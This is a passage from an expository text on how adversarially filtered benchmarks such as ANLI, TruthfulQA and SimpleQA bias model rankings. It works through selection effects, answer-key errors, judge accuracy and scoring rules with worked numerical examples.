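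This could account for much of the difference between one filter's ranking and another's, but not for what happened when a model's own base was the target. Random reordering moves models up as well as down, and it should mostly move the weakest ones up, but no model rose in 72 comparisons. Filtering also tended to lower the target's own average score more than other models' scores. The size of the falls is harder to interpret, because a model that starts near the top has more room to fall than to rise and would probably have lost some places under any strong filter.

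Reka Core's fall from third place to eighth could plausibly have been due to chance, because there was one target and only 100 hard prompts. Phang and colleagues repeated the comparison with many targets and found an effect in the same direction each time. Their result is also relevant to the earlier worked example, where the successor's mistakes overlapped with A's no more than a rival's did. A successor built on the same base would probably share more of A's weaknesses, so it would show less false progress on A's hard set but be at a greater disadvantage against rivals.

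### Questions on which people disagree

Five annotators labelled each test example in MNLI and SNLI. The datasets' builders kept an example only if at least three annotators chose the same label, which became the answer key. Phang and colleagues used these votes to see which examples survived the filters. The table gives the average share of annotators who agreed on the label.

| Target model | MNLI, questions left (%) | SNLI, questions left (%) |
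|---|---|---|
| None (full test) | 88.5 | 88.1 |
| Weakest of the 18 | 87.2 | 85.8 |
| BERT-Base | 81.3 | 79.2 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 75.4 | 75.0 |
| Strongest of the 18 | 73.2 | 73.2 |

On the full MNLI test, about 4.4 of the five annotators chose the majority label on average. On the questions that remained after filtering against the strongest target model, the average was about 3.7, and the lowest possible is 3. Among the questions removed in the first round, agreement was about 91% regardless of which model was the target.

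The votes can't show whether a contested question is difficult, ambiguous or mislabelled. Bowman and Dahl's example of an ambiguous question is whether "Ed ate a burrito" entails "Ed ate a sandwich". Most American speakers would say no, but some regulators have argued for yes. Bowman and Dahl also cite a finding that about 20% of the examples in several inference datasets are significantly ambiguous. A model can learn from the training data which label annotators usually choose in such cases, and so match the answer key more often than any one person would, without understanding the text any better.

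Contested questions therefore have more influence on the ranking after filtering, although their answer keys are the least certain. Phang and colleagues suggest collecting more votes on these questions and scoring models on how well they predict the split. If 60% of people answer yes, a model would do best by giving yes a probability of 60%. Scoring against a single correct label discards the information about how people's answers were divided.

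### ANLI and AdversarialQA

Phang and colleagues also ran a smaller test on two datasets that people had written against a live target. The first was ANLI, a set of inference examples that Nie and colleagues built in three rounds. After each round, they set aside a new test set and trained a new target on the enlarged data.

The first-round target, BERT-Large, was trained on SNLI and MNLI, and the second-round target, RoBERTa-Large, was also trained on the first-round examples. *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* (Williams, Thrush and Kiela, 2020) describes the third-round target as an ensemble of several RoBERTa-Large models, with the second-round examples added to its training data. The third round also took its passages from several kinds of text instead of Wikipedia alone. A lower score in that round could therefore reflect the new target, its extra training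 or the new passages.

The extra training is meant to make writers change the kinds of examples they write. Williams, Thrush and Kiela sorted the examples by the kind of reasoning they required, and expected writers to try many kinds and then settle on those that worked best against the current target. A target that has trained on first-round examples about numbers, for instance, should be better at them, which gives writers in the next round a reason to try other kinds.

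Phang and colleagues fine-tuned their models only on SNLI and MNLI, then tested them on the ANLI validation sets. On the first round, about half the models scored at chance, while the stronger ones did clearly better. On the second and third rounds, only the largest DeBERTa models scored above chance. RoBERTa-Large, the target model in both of those rounds, scored well below chance. It was again a new copy and had seen no ANLI training data, so it probably shared the original target's tendency towards particular wrong answers.

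The second dataset was AdversarialQA, the reading questions from *Beat the AI*, for which workers wrote separate sets of questions against BiDAF (an older reading system), BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large. Again, questions written against a stronger target were harder for all the models, and they seemed hardest for the target itself. The evidence is limited because, across both datasets, only BERT-Large and RoBERTa-Large both served as targets and took the tests. Changing the target in a filtering experiment takes only computing time, but in a writing experiment it requires paying people to write a new dataset.

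### The dispute over moving targets

Nie and colleagues presented ANLI's rounds as a way to avoid saturation, arguing that the process can continue indefinitely and make the benchmark a moving target. In 2021 Douwe Kiela, who had worked on ANLI, and colleagues extended the idea with Dynabench, a platform where people can keep writing examples against current models. Its documentation, as quoted by Bowman and Dahl, lists four problems with fixed benchmarks: they saturate, they contain artifacts (accidental clues that give away the answer), researchers overfit to them, and their scores can be deceiving. Writing against a current model helps most with the first two, because writers can always move on to the latest model, and an example doesn't count as a success if a clue leads the model to the right answer.

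Bowman and Dahl accept most of the complaints but reject the remedy. They argue that a model's failures are neither necessary nor sufficient for a good test. Filtering can remove every question about a skill that the target model has mastered, even if the task depends on it, so a later model could lose that skill without its score dropping. They also argue that a clear improvement on a valid benchmark should carry over to any other reasonable test of the same task. The filtered versions of MNLI don't meet that standard, because one model can score higher than another on one version and lower on a different version.

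They would rather have larger tests with more carefully checked labels, but they see a place for occasional competitions in which people write questions against several systems and the organisers compare how hard each one is to defeat. This avoids the bias against a single target, because every system faces questions aimed at its own weaknesses. *Beat the AI* made this kind of comparison by reporting how often workers beat each of its three targets.

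The two sides partly want different things from the data. Examples that a model gets wrong can be useful for training even if they are bad for ranking models. The evidence is mixed. In studies that Phang and colleagues cite, training on such examples improved results on other adversarial tests but worsened them on ordinary text from new sources, while training over many successive rounds gave better results. Changing the test each round also makes progress harder to measure, because scores from different rounds come from different questions and aren't directly comparable.

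Bowman also co-authored the filtering experiment, which reaches a milder conclusion than his paper with Dahl. Phang and colleagues consider adversarial construction workable if researchers test a wide range of models and don't use the target model's score to measure the set's difficulty. They also suggest filtering with several different models at once, which might spread the disadvantage but would take more computation and still favour contested questions.

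A later method avoids selecting on failure. *Improving Model Evaluation using SMART Filtering of Benchmark Datasets* (2024) describes a filter that removes a question as easy only if seven leading open models from different organisations all answer it correctly with high confidence. The filter also removes near-duplicates and questions that the models can answer from the options alone. On ARC, a set of science questions, the filter removed 69% of the questions and lowered the best model's score from 93.9% to 83.0%. The rankings of 29 models before and after filtering had a Kendall's tau of about 0.95 on ARC and 0.98 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Tau measures how many pairs of models keep their order, and 0.95 means that about 10 of the 406 pairs changed places.

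The models' order stays the same because a question that every model gets right can't affect it. Suppose one model solves 900 of 1,000 questions and another solves 880, and both solve the same 600 easy ones. Without those 600, they solve 300 and 280 of 400, or 75% and 70%, so the gap grows from 2 points to 5. The method's developers also kept a random tenth of the easy questions so that they could notice if a future model lost the ability to answer them, which partly meets Bowman and Dahl's objection. They tried to remove wrong answer keys but failed, and they warn that the share of wrong keys may rise after filtering.

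### Recent checks for bias from the models that build a test

Developers now often use several language models to write a benchmark. Two teams have checked whether this affects those models' scores, and both report no systematic advantage. However, neither team selected for questions that models failed, so their results provide little evidence about hard benchmarks.

In *JMedEthicBench*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) built Japanese conversations in which a user gradually presses a model to help violate medical ethics. Five models wrote 3,350 harmful requests, and five others responded to them. The team kept the 1,935 requests that at least two of the responding models refused. Refusing was correct, so this selection favoured requests that the models had handled well. Any resulting bias should raise the scores of those model families, whereas selecting failures should lower them.

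On a safety scale from 1 to 10, the 15 tested models from the five filtering families averaged about 7.3, and three models from outside averaged 6.2. The difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.30), but with only three outside models, the test had little chance of detecting a difference. For significance at the 5% level, the outside model would have had to score lower in at least 40 of the 45 possible pairings with the other 15 models. The team also calculated a 95% interval of 0.03 to 2.11 points for the difference, which allows for almost no advantage or a very large one. The comparison also can't separate bias from real differences in safety. The Claude and GPT families scored far above the outside models, and Gemini and DeepSeek scored below them.

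Liu and colleagues' other check is more informative. Models from four families had turned the requests into full conversations. For three of these families, the team compared scores on conversations written by the same family with scores on those written by others, adjusting for each model's average and each conversation's difficulty. Gemini and Qwen showed no significant difference. Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations that a Claude model had written (p < 0.001). This is evidence against a familiarity advantage, as Liu and colleagues say, but it could also reflect a bias against the builder. A ceiling effect could also explain the result. Claude models averaged 8.8 out of 10, so if the Claude-written conversations were milder, other models' scores could have risen more than Claude's had room to, and the adjustment for difficulty would then make Claude look worse.

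von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2026), in *AUTOBAXBUILDER*, describe a system that writes programming tasks and tests whether a model's code works and resists attack. They built 40 scenarios with GPT-5 in charge and three other companies' models helping, and another 40 with Gemini 3 Pro in charge and a different set of helpers. The rankings of the 14 models on the two sets had a correlation of 0.93 for working code and 0.91 for code that was also secure. This selection, too, leaned towards the builders' successes, because the system discarded a scenario unless at least one solution, revised where necessary, passed all the functional tests.

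Models that range from a small Qwen model to the best of their time can easily produce high correlations, so the researchers also looked for bias directly. Using the scores of the six models that had helped build neither set, they fitted a line that predicts a model's score on one set from its score on the other. The eight models that had helped build a set did not depart systematically from this line. But all six models used to fit it came from the same families as the builders, five from families behind the first set and one from a family behind the second. If a whole family had an advantage, it would have shifted the line too, hiding part of the bias.

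The check also has limited precision. Its 560 tasks are 40 scenarios, each repeated in 14 programming frameworks, and results on versions of the same scenario are likely to be related. For a model scoring 36%, the standard error is about 2 points if all 560 tasks are independent and nearly 8 points if only the 40 scenarios are independent. A bias as large as Core's extra drop of about 7 points could easily go unnoticed in a single model.

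Two other studies did find that tests written by a model were biased in that model's favour. In *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025) had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4.1 and Claude Opus 4 write texts in less common languages, translate one another's texts into English and grade the translations. On average, each model ranked itself first when it both wrote and graded the test. This advantage was smaller when the model wrote the texts but an independent program graded the translations.

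*Silencer* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured each model's score relative to the average of seven models. The models' relative scores were higher on tests they had written themselves than on a human-written test, by about 0.10 in mathematics and 0.06 in language. Roughly two-thirds of the effect in mathematics and four-fifths in language came from wrong answer keys. A model that makes a mistake when writing the key tends to repeat it when taking the test, and the mistake is then marked correct. In a hard set, by contrast, wrong keys lower the target's score. AUTOBAXBUILDER may have avoided much of this problem because it runs the code, so a model gains nothing by repeating a mistake unless the tests contain it too.

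### Using human answers to find the faulty questions

Changing the models that build or filter a test doesn't reveal which of its questions are faulty. In *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, Sung, Gor and colleagues propose using human answers to find them. A question that skilled people get right and models get wrong probably exposes a weakness in the models. If skilled people also get it wrong, the question may be ambiguous, have the wrong answer in its key, or be hard for everyone.

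Their measure, AdvScore, starts from item response theory, a method for analysing exams. It estimates a skill β for every person and model, and a difficulty θ and a slope γ for every question. The probability of a correct answer is

p = 1/(1 + e^(−γ(β − θ)))

The slope describes how strongly success depends on skill. On an ambiguous question, skill makes little difference, so the slope is near zero and everyone's probability is close to one half. The score of a question is then

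AdvScore = μ/(1 + δ) × (1 + κ)

where μ is the probability that a skilled human answers correctly minus the probability that a skilled model does. "Skilled" means the average of those with above-average skill in each group. The discount δ measures how much the probabilities of the best human answerers differ from one another, and the bonus κ, which equals 1 − e^(−γ), rewards questions that separate strong answerers from weak ones.

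If a question has difficulty 0, a skilled human has skill 1 and a skilled model has skill 0, a slope of 2 gives them 88% and 50% chances of answering correctly, so μ is 0.38 and the score before the discount is 0.71. With a slope of 0.1, μ is only about 0.02, and the score falls to about 0.03. The formula therefore identifies ambiguous questions mainly by their slope. The discount, which is also meant to identify them, adds little because a slope near zero gives all the experts nearly the same probability, so δ is also close to zero. On the four datasets that Sung and colleagues examined, δ averaged between 0.01 and 0.11, enough to reduce a score by about a tenth at most.

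All four datasets were meant to be adversarial, but only two had positive scores. The team's own dataset, AdvQA, scored 0.31, and the questions from *Trick Me If You Can* scored 0.13. FM2, a set of claims to check, scored −0.07, and Bamboogle, a set of general-knowledge questions, scored −0.21. The negative scores mean that skilled models did better on these two sets than skilled people. When the team recalculated the scores with the models available in each year from 2020 to 2024, the *Trick Me If You Can* questions started highest and then fell sharply. Questions that a target model got wrong when they were new can therefore stop being adversarial without being changed.

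AdvQA also shows how much human checking such a set can need. Writers submitted 399 questions while watching the answers of several systems. An editor and the trivia experts who played against the models then removed the poor questions, leaving 182. AdvScore doesn't measure bias against those systems, because it combines the skilled models into one average. It also needs people who can answer the questions, and finding them becomes expensive when the questions require specialist knowledge.

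## TruthfulQA: questions written against GPT-3

When benchmark builders keep the questions that a large model fails, smaller models can outscore it even if they know much less. This probably contributed to the finding by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) that the largest models were generally the least truthful on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat popular misconceptions. They had chosen more than half of the questions by testing them on the largest version of GPT-3, a language model from OpenAI.

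TruthfulQA has 817 short questions in 38 categories, such as health, law and conspiracies. Lin and colleagues wanted to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false statements that a model makes because they are common in its training text. When they asked GPT-3 what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, it answered that you may develop arthritis. A larger model learns its training text better, so it should make fewer mistakes in multiplication but repeat more myths. They therefore expected larger models to score lower on the benchmark, a pattern they call inverse scaling.

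### Two batches of questions

Lin and colleagues first wrote questions that some people would answer falsely. They ran the target model, GPT-3 with 175 billion parameters, several times on each question and dropped those it consistently got right. This left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used what they had learned to write 380 "unfiltered" questions, which they did not test on the target model. The main results combine both sets. The filter was fairly mild, since a question that GPT-3 got right half the time would usually be kept.

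Two outside researchers checked the answer key. One chose between a true and a false reference answer for 100 questions and disagreed with the key on 7%. The other answered 250 questions with access to the internet, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of the answers false. After these checks, Lin and colleagues reworded 43 questions and estimated that people would dispute 2–6% of their judgments. GPT-3 failed most of the questions, so those with faulty keys could have made up only a small part of the filtered batch.

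### Larger models scored lower

An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "I have no comment" is truthful. Lin and colleagues did the grading, without knowing which model had produced each answer, and also judged whether the answer was informative. The person who answered 250 of the questions was truthful on 94% and both truthful and informative on 87%. The best model was the largest GPT-3, prompted to avoid myths and to comment only when certain. It was truthful on 58% of the questions, but both truthful and informative on only 21%.

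With the default prompt, the smallest GPT-3 (350 million parameters) gave truthful answers to 37.0% of the questions, and the largest to 20.4%. In GPT-Neo/J, a family of models similar to GPT-3, the figure fell from 43.6% for the smallest model to 26.8% for the largest.

Much of the small models' lead came from answers that were true but uninformative. These made up about 23% of the smallest GPT-3's answers, compared with 2% of the largest's. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, for example, the smallest answered "You smash a mirror", while the largest predicted seven years of bad luck. If only answers that were both true and informative count, the largest GPT-3 scores higher than the smallest (18.2% against 14.2%), and the same is true in the other three model families tested. But larger models also gave more answers that were informative and false (79% against 59% for GPT-3),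 which are the answers most likely to mislead people.

### The filtered and unfiltered questions compared

Lin and colleagues also plotted the results for each batch separately. Their results table lists average truth scores for all the questions and for the unfiltered ones, so we can work out the averages for the filtered ones. These averages include partial credit, so they differ a little from the percentages above.

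| Model | All 817 questions | 437 filtered | 380 unfiltered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 33.0 | 28.8 | 37.8 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 30.9 | 30.3 | 31.6 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 23.6 | 21.7 | 25.8 |
| GPT-3, 175 billion (target) | 20.9 | 14.4 | 28.4 |
| GPT-Neo, 125 million | 38.5 | 38.6 | 38.4 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 26.1 | 23.8 | 28.7 |

Selection does not explain the whole trend. On the unfiltered questions, the largest GPT-3 still scored 9.4 points below the smallest, compared with 14.4 points on the filtered ones. By Miller's formula, the standard error of the 9.4-point difference is at most about 3.4 points, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

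However, the last step of the trend appears only in the filtered questions. From 6.7 billion to 175 billion parameters, GPT-3's score fell by 7.3 points on the filtered questions and rose by 2.6 on the unfiltered ones. The rise could be due to chance, but the unfiltered questions alone would not have supported calling the largest GPT-3 the least truthful of its family. The filter also affected comparisons between families. GPT-J led the largest GPT-3 by 5.2 points overall but by only 0.3 on the unfiltered questions.

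The target did 14 points worse on the filtered batch than on the unfiltered one, the largest gap of any model. The same GPT-3 model had a gap of about 7 points with no prompt, 5 with a chat prompt and 2 with the prompt that discouraged myths. The filter had evidently selected for failures that GPT-3 made with one particular prompt. But the smallest GPT-3 had a gap of 9 points, so the filtered questions may also have been somewhat harder for other reasons.

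The unfiltered questions are not a neutral comparison either, because the writers had just learned what GPT-3 got wrong. *Scaling Language Models* (2021), DeepMind's report on its Gopher model, notes that GPT-3's score will naturally be low for this reason, but that the downward trend also appears in model families that were not used in the filtering. The trend is clearest in GPT-Neo/J, which is similar to GPT-3 and so probably shares some of its weaknesses. In the other two families, the largest model scored 3 to 5 points below the smallest on the unfiltered questions, a difference that could be due to chance.

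Lin and colleagues ran two further tests to check whether odd wording alone explained the models' failures. In the first, they changed one to three words to turn each question into ordinary trivia, for example by asking about mops instead of broomsticks. Larger models did better on these, so the form of the questions was not the problem. Selection bias would also predict an improvement, though, because the new questions had not been selected for GPT-3's failures. The second test, which paraphrased the original questions, is more informative about selection. Scores barely changed, and GPT-3 said under both wordings that a goldfish has a three-second memory. If most of the original failures had been flukes, many would have disappeared under the new wording.

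### How a small model can win on a hard set

Suppose a large model solves 800 of 1,000 questions and a small one solves 400, including 20 of the 200 that the large model fails. On a hard set made of those 200, the small model scores 10% and the large model scores 0%, although the small model solves half as many questions overall. If each question had two options, the small model would score about 50% on the hard set by guessing.

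A small model can also succeed because it never learned the false belief a question targets, such as the superstition about mirrors, and so can't repeat it. In that case the larger model has a real weakness, which is what Lin and colleagues were looking for. A low score on the hard set doesn't show whether the cause is this weakness or luck, and neither explanation implies that larger models are less truthful on ordinary questions.

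A similar pattern appeared in Vibe-Eval, which Reka wrote partly against its own model Core. Reka Edge and Idefics-2, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, solved some hard prompts that Core, Claude Opus, Gemini Pro 1.5 and GPT-4V all failed. Padlewski and colleagues suggest that larger models may rely too much on language and too little on the image. One of their two examples asks for the colour of a hat, which is blue. The other asks for a ranking of three methods, which has only six possible orders, and its reference answer is the one that mixes up "audio" and "visual".

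A model could guess either answer. The frontier models all failed more than 50 of the hard prompts, so a small model that guessed right one time in ten would solve at least five of them. Edge and Idefics-2 scored lower than even Core over the whole hard set. The suggestion about language may be correct for some prompts, but testing it would take new prompts of the same kind, chosen without looking at which models fail them.

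McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues (2023), in *Inverse Scaling*, guarded against this kind of error when they ran a public contest for tasks on which larger models do worse. Entrants submitted results on GPT-3, and the organisers then ran the tasks on private models from Anthropic and DeepMind, where a trend that came from choosing examples to suit GPT-3 would probably not have appeared. The organisers also had people check the answers, because a simple true-or-false test with its labels switched would almost certainly show inverse scaling. For the 11 winning tasks, people agreed with at least 98% of the labels. Even so, still larger models improved again on several of these tasks.

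### The trend in later models

TruthfulQA's trend also reversed. In a later version of Lin and colleagues' paper, the multiple-choice scores of newer models from Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI rose slowly with model size. Extrapolating the trend for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 fine-tuned to follow instructions, gave a score of only 48% at 10²⁰ parameters, although Lin and colleagues expected faster progress in practice.

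*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) reports that DeepMind's Chinchilla, a smaller model than Gopher trained on more text, scored 43.6% on TruthfulQA, compared with 29.5% for Gopher. With ten worked examples in the prompt, Chinchilla reached 66.7%. The paper concludes that better modelling of the training text can by itself improve the score substantially, contrary to what Lin and colleagues found in 2021. These scores aren't comparable with GPT-3's, because DeepMind showed the model all the options together, whereas Lin and colleagues measured the probability the model assigned to each answer separately.

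In *WebGPT* (2021), OpenAI fine-tuned versions of GPT-3 to search the web. The share of written answers that were both true and informative rose with model size in these versions but not in GPT-3 itself.

In January 2025 the benchmark's developers wrote in *New, improved multiple-choice TruthfulQA* that inverse scaling no longer held even for base models, though they were unsure about written answers. This counts against the strong form of the 2021 prediction, that a base model should repeat more myths as it improves because it learns only to imitate text. They also found that chat models scored well above base models of similar general ability, which they attribute to the additional training. Some of that training may have targeted TruthfulQA or questions like it.

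Current scores are hard to compare. LLM Stats' *TruthfulQA* page ranks Microsoft's Phi-3.5-MoE first at 77.5%, while Wizwand's *Trustworthiness Evaluation on TruthfulQA* lists 81.9% for Qwen3-235B in May 2026. Neither site's top entries include the leading models of late 2026.

### Answer patterns in the multiple-choice version

The original multiple-choice version had one true answer and several false ones, many of them paraphrases of one another. For the question of whether water can be turned into wine, three answers begin with "Yes" and one with "No". Since only one answer can be right, it is probably the one that differs from the others. TurnTrout (2025) calculated in *Gaming TruthfulQA* that simple rules of this kind could in theory reach 79.6% accuracy without using the question.

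The developers responded with a version that pairs one true answer with one false one. Scores on the two versions correlated closely, and nearly all models scored higher on the new one. The developers took both results as a sign that models had not been exploiting the extra options. The higher scores are weak evidence, because guessing yields 50% on the new version and only about 23% on the old. A model that reliably answered 60% of the questions correctly and guessed on the rest would score 80% on the new version and 69% on the old, so exploiting the paraphrases could have added up to 11 points to its old score without raising it above the new one.

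The answers in the new version have patterns of their own. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model on the answers to half the questions, without showing it any questions. It picked the right answer 83% of the time on the other half. Some of this accuracy may come from real knowledge, since many answers are full sentences that a reader can recognise as false without seeing the question.

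Namjoo, Ogasawara and colleagues (2026), in *Judging by the Cover*, ruled that out by using only six features of the wording, such as length and the number of negations. A simple classifier still distinguished true answers from false ones 68.9% of the time. The paper's project page reports that 25% of the true answers open with a negation, compared with 6% of the false ones. This naturally happens when questions are written to elicit a misconception, because the correct answer is often a denial. Removing 314 of the 790 pairs reduced the classifier's accuracy to 52.2% and largely preserved the ranking of 14 models.

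Multiple-choice grading can also fail in simpler ways. In a 30-question test in *TriEval* (2026), Claude Haiku scored 0% because it wrote explanations when the grading program required a single letter.

### The fine-tuned judge

To grade written answers cheaply, Lin and colleagues fine-tuned a 6.7-billion-parameter GPT-3, which they called GPT-judge. They trained it on about 6,900 reference answers and 15,500 model answers that people had labelled true or false. To check how well it graded answers from unfamiliar models, they trained it on three of the four model families and tested it on the fourth.

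TruthfulQA reports that its judge is 90–96% accurate, but the results for individual models and prompts go as low as 80%. The judge's accuracy also depends on how often a model is truthful. On the largest GPT-3's answers, the judge matched the human labels 96.2% of the time, but marking every answer false would have matched them 79.6% of the time. On the human participant's answers, it matched the labels 89.5% of the time, less than the 94% it would have reached by marking every answer true.

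The judge was especially error-prone on long or qualified answers. It marked one answer false because of a joke about the Loch Ness Monster, though the answer went on to name the salmon as the lake's largest animal. The 80% figure comes from GPT-3 with a prompt that made it write like a blogger. The judge rated 40.5% of those answers true, while people rated 35.7% true.

Newer models write more answers of this kind. WebGPT's developers used human graders because its answers differed too much from those in the judge's training data. In preliminary checks on InstructGPT, TruthfulQA's developers found that the judge overestimated the model's truthfulness. InstructGPT often hedged, and hedging was correlated with true answers in the training data.

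Some researchers now use a general model as the judge and give it the reference answers. *Listen to the Layers* (2026) does this, and reports truthfulness multiplied by informativeness as the share of answers that are both truthful and informative. Multiplying the two overall percentages can badly misstate that share. For the smallest GPT-3, 37.0% × 72.7% is about 27%, nearly twice the actual 14.2%. For the largest, the product is about 20%, close to the actual 18.2%, so multiplying would again rank the smallest model above the largest.

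## SimpleQA: factual questions that GPT-4 got wrong

TruthfulQA's judge had trouble with long and hedged answers. SimpleQA, which OpenAI published in 2024, largely avoids this problem by asking only for short facts, such as who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010 (Michio Sugeno). *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI's trainers, whom it hires to write and label data, produced the 4,326 questions. Models answer them without searching the web.

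Each question needed one indisputable answer that would not change over time. Writers could not ask where the Obamas met, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right, so they had to ask in which city or at which company. The questions also had to be hard, so writers looked at four responses from OpenAI's own models and kept a question only if at least one response was wrong.

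### One wrong response out of four

For most of the work, all four responses came from versions of GPT-4 with different release dates. Towards the end, OpenAI replaced one of them with the weaker GPT-3.5, to make the questions slightly easier and tell small models apart. (OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a looser rule, under which "most" questions had to draw a false answer from GPT-4o or GPT-3.5.)

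Requiring at least one wrong response out of four selects much less strongly than requiring all four to be wrong. If each response is right with probability p, independently of the others, a question passes the first rule with probability 1 − p⁴ and the second with probability (1 − p)⁴.

| Chance that each response is right | Kept if at least one of four is wrong | Kept if all four are wrong |
|---|---|---|
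| 0% | 100% | 100% |
| 25% | 99.6% | 31.6% |
| 50% | 93.8% | 6.3% |
| 75% | 68.4% | 0.4% |
| 90% | 34.4% | 0.01% |
| 100% | 0% | 0% |

OpenAI's one-in-four rule mostly removes questions that the models get right every time. It keeps nearly all the questions they answer inconsistently, and even a third of those they get right nine times out of ten. In the first section's example, model A never solved 200 of the 1,000 questions and solved another 200 half the time. OpenAI's rule would keep about 388 questions. A sometimes solves 48% of those, compared with 20% of the original set, and would score about 24% on a new run. Under the stricter rule, about 213 questions would remain and A would score 3%. OpenAI's rule still lowers A's score far below 70%, but it leaves less room for regression to the mean, because the four runs already include some of A's successes.

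SimpleQA's rule selected even less strongly against any one model. SimpleQA could keep a question because an old version of GPT-4 got it wrong, even if the newest version got it right. Late in the process, it could keep a question that only GPT-3.5 got wrong. GPT-4o's score of 38.2% is therefore unsurprising for a test made of questions that models in its own family got wrong.

Trainers marked each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, and only incorrect responses counted toward keeping a question. If every response was "I don't know," the trainer had to discard the question. The rule therefore selected for questions that OpenAI's models answered incorrectly, not just questions they couldn't answer.

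Trainers had to start again with a new question whenever all four responses were right, so the rule also encouraged them to find an obscure kind of question that worked and reuse it. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) counts 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded and blames such repetition on the trainers' incentives.

Wei and colleagues also used SimpleQA to measure whether models' confidence matches their accuracy. They asked each question 100 times and found that the more often a model repeated its most common answer, the more likely that answer was to be correct. They also asked models to state their confidence, and all of them overstated it. Selection may have exaggerated this overconfidence. Suppose a model is 75% confident on each of 1,000 questions and gets 750 right, which is perfect calibration. If it always answers those 750 correctly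 and always fails the others, the selection rule keeps only the 250 failures, on which the model is 75% confident and never right.

### Checking the answer key and the judge

A second trainer answered each question without seeing the first trainer's answer. OpenAI kept the question only if the two answers matched and the trainers' sources came from at least two websites. A third trainer then answered a random 1,000 of the finished questions, and the automatic judge, a version of ChatGPT, rejected 56 of the answers. Wei and colleagues checked all 56 by hand. The judge had wrongly rejected 15, and the third trainer had made a mistake in 13. In the other 28, the question or the answer key was faulty, so the estimated error rate of the benchmark is about 3%.

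Some of the faulty questions were ambiguous, such as one that did not specify driving or flying distance. Others had two right answers or reputable sources that disagreed. The check would miss an error that misled all three trainers, which could have happened because Wikipedia was a source for about 3,500 of the questions. But GPT-4o failed to answer 62% of SimpleQA's questions correctly, so a 3% error rate would account for only about one in 20 of those failures.

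To check the judge, Wei and colleagues read 100 responses that it had marked correct, 100 marked incorrect and 100 marked not attempted. They disagreed with it on two of the 300. Unlike the agreement rates for Vibe-Eval, this figure does not leave out ties.

SimpleQA's questions make grading easy. About 82% of the answers are dates, people, numbers or places, and the judge only has to check whether the response contains the right one. Vibe-Eval's judge also had to award partial credit for flawed responses. But limiting the questions to short facts makes SimpleQA a narrow test. Wei and colleagues leave open whether a model that gets short facts right also writes accurate long answers.

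Even a good judge's mistakes matter more when most of the answers are right. The judge rejected 56 of the third trainer's answers, but 15 of those were correct. For GPT-4o, which got most questions wrong, a similar number of mistakes would hardly change the score.

Haas and colleagues later looked for the judge's weak points by having it grade each response ten times and reading those on which its verdicts varied most. Many of these responses involved numbers. For example, the judge had rejected a response of 8,333 United Nations volunteers because the reference answer was 8,282, but the revised key accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding such ranges raised the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same questions. The original instructions required more precision, so a person following them might have agreed with the judge. A high agreement rate shows that the judge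 applies its rules as people would, but the rules can still be too strict.

### Claude's low score as a check for bias

Wei and colleagues knew that a test built to be hard for GPT-4o might be easy for other models, so they also ran Anthropic's Claude models on it. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 28.9% right, and they concluded that SimpleQA was probably hard for frontier models in general. The last column below shows right answers minus wrong answers.

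| Model | Correct (%) | Not attempted (%) | Incorrect (%) | Correct when attempted (%) | Correct minus incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o1-preview | 42.7 | 9.2 | 48.1 | 47.0 | −5.4 |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 1.0 | 60.8 | 38.6 | −22.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 35.0 | 36.1 | 44.5 | −7.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 39.6 | 36.9 | 38.8 | −13.4 |

(The paper prints 38.0% for GPT-4o in the fourth column of figures, but 38.2 out of 99.0 is 38.6%.)

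Claude's score shows that the questions aren't hard only for OpenAI's models, but the selection could still have lowered GPT-4o's score more than Claude's. Suppose that, before any selection, GPT-4o would have got 75% of the trainers' questions right and Claude 60%. If the selection cut that lead from 15 points to 9, the selection bias against GPT-4o relative to Claude would be 6 points, even though both models would still score low.

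A better check would compare the same models on similar questions that nobody had selected because a model got them wrong. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) comes close to this. It used a language model to write 5,000 short questions from Wikipedia pages, and a sample suggested that about 97% had correct answer keys. GPT-4o got 52.6% right and the older Claude 3 Sonnet 19.0%, a lead of 33.6 points. On SimpleQA the scores were 38.2% and 5.7%, a lead of 32.5 points. These results show no sign of a large penalty for GPT-4o. But if SimpleQA's questions are also more obscure, that may have hurt the weaker model more and hidden a bias against GPT-4o.

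GPT-4o's 9.3-point lead over Claude 3.5 Sonnet in correct answers reflects how often each model guesses as well as its factual knowledge. Claude declined to answer 35% of the questions, while GPT-4o declined 1%. If Claude had guessed on all the questions it declined and got 27% right, it would have matched GPT-4o's score. Claude was right more often than GPT-4o on the questions it attempted, though it probably skipped the ones it was least likely to get right. Claude scores well ahead of GPT-4o if each wrong answer loses a point.

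Wei and colleagues combine the share correct and the share correct when attempted into one number, the F-score:

F = 2c/(2c + 2i + n)

where c, i and n are the numbers of correct, incorrect and unattempted questions. GPT-4o gets 38.4% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 35.0%. Wei and colleagues point out that guessing always pays under this score when a model is more than half sure. The actual threshold is lower. Attempting one more question adds 1 to the denominator and, on average, twice the chance of being right to the numerator, so a guess pays whenever that chance is more than half the current F-score. At 35% the threshold is 17.5%, and Claude would have gained by making guesses that were wrong four times out of five. Wei and colleagues suggest deducting a fixed penalty for each wrong answer instead, although someone then has to choose the penalty.

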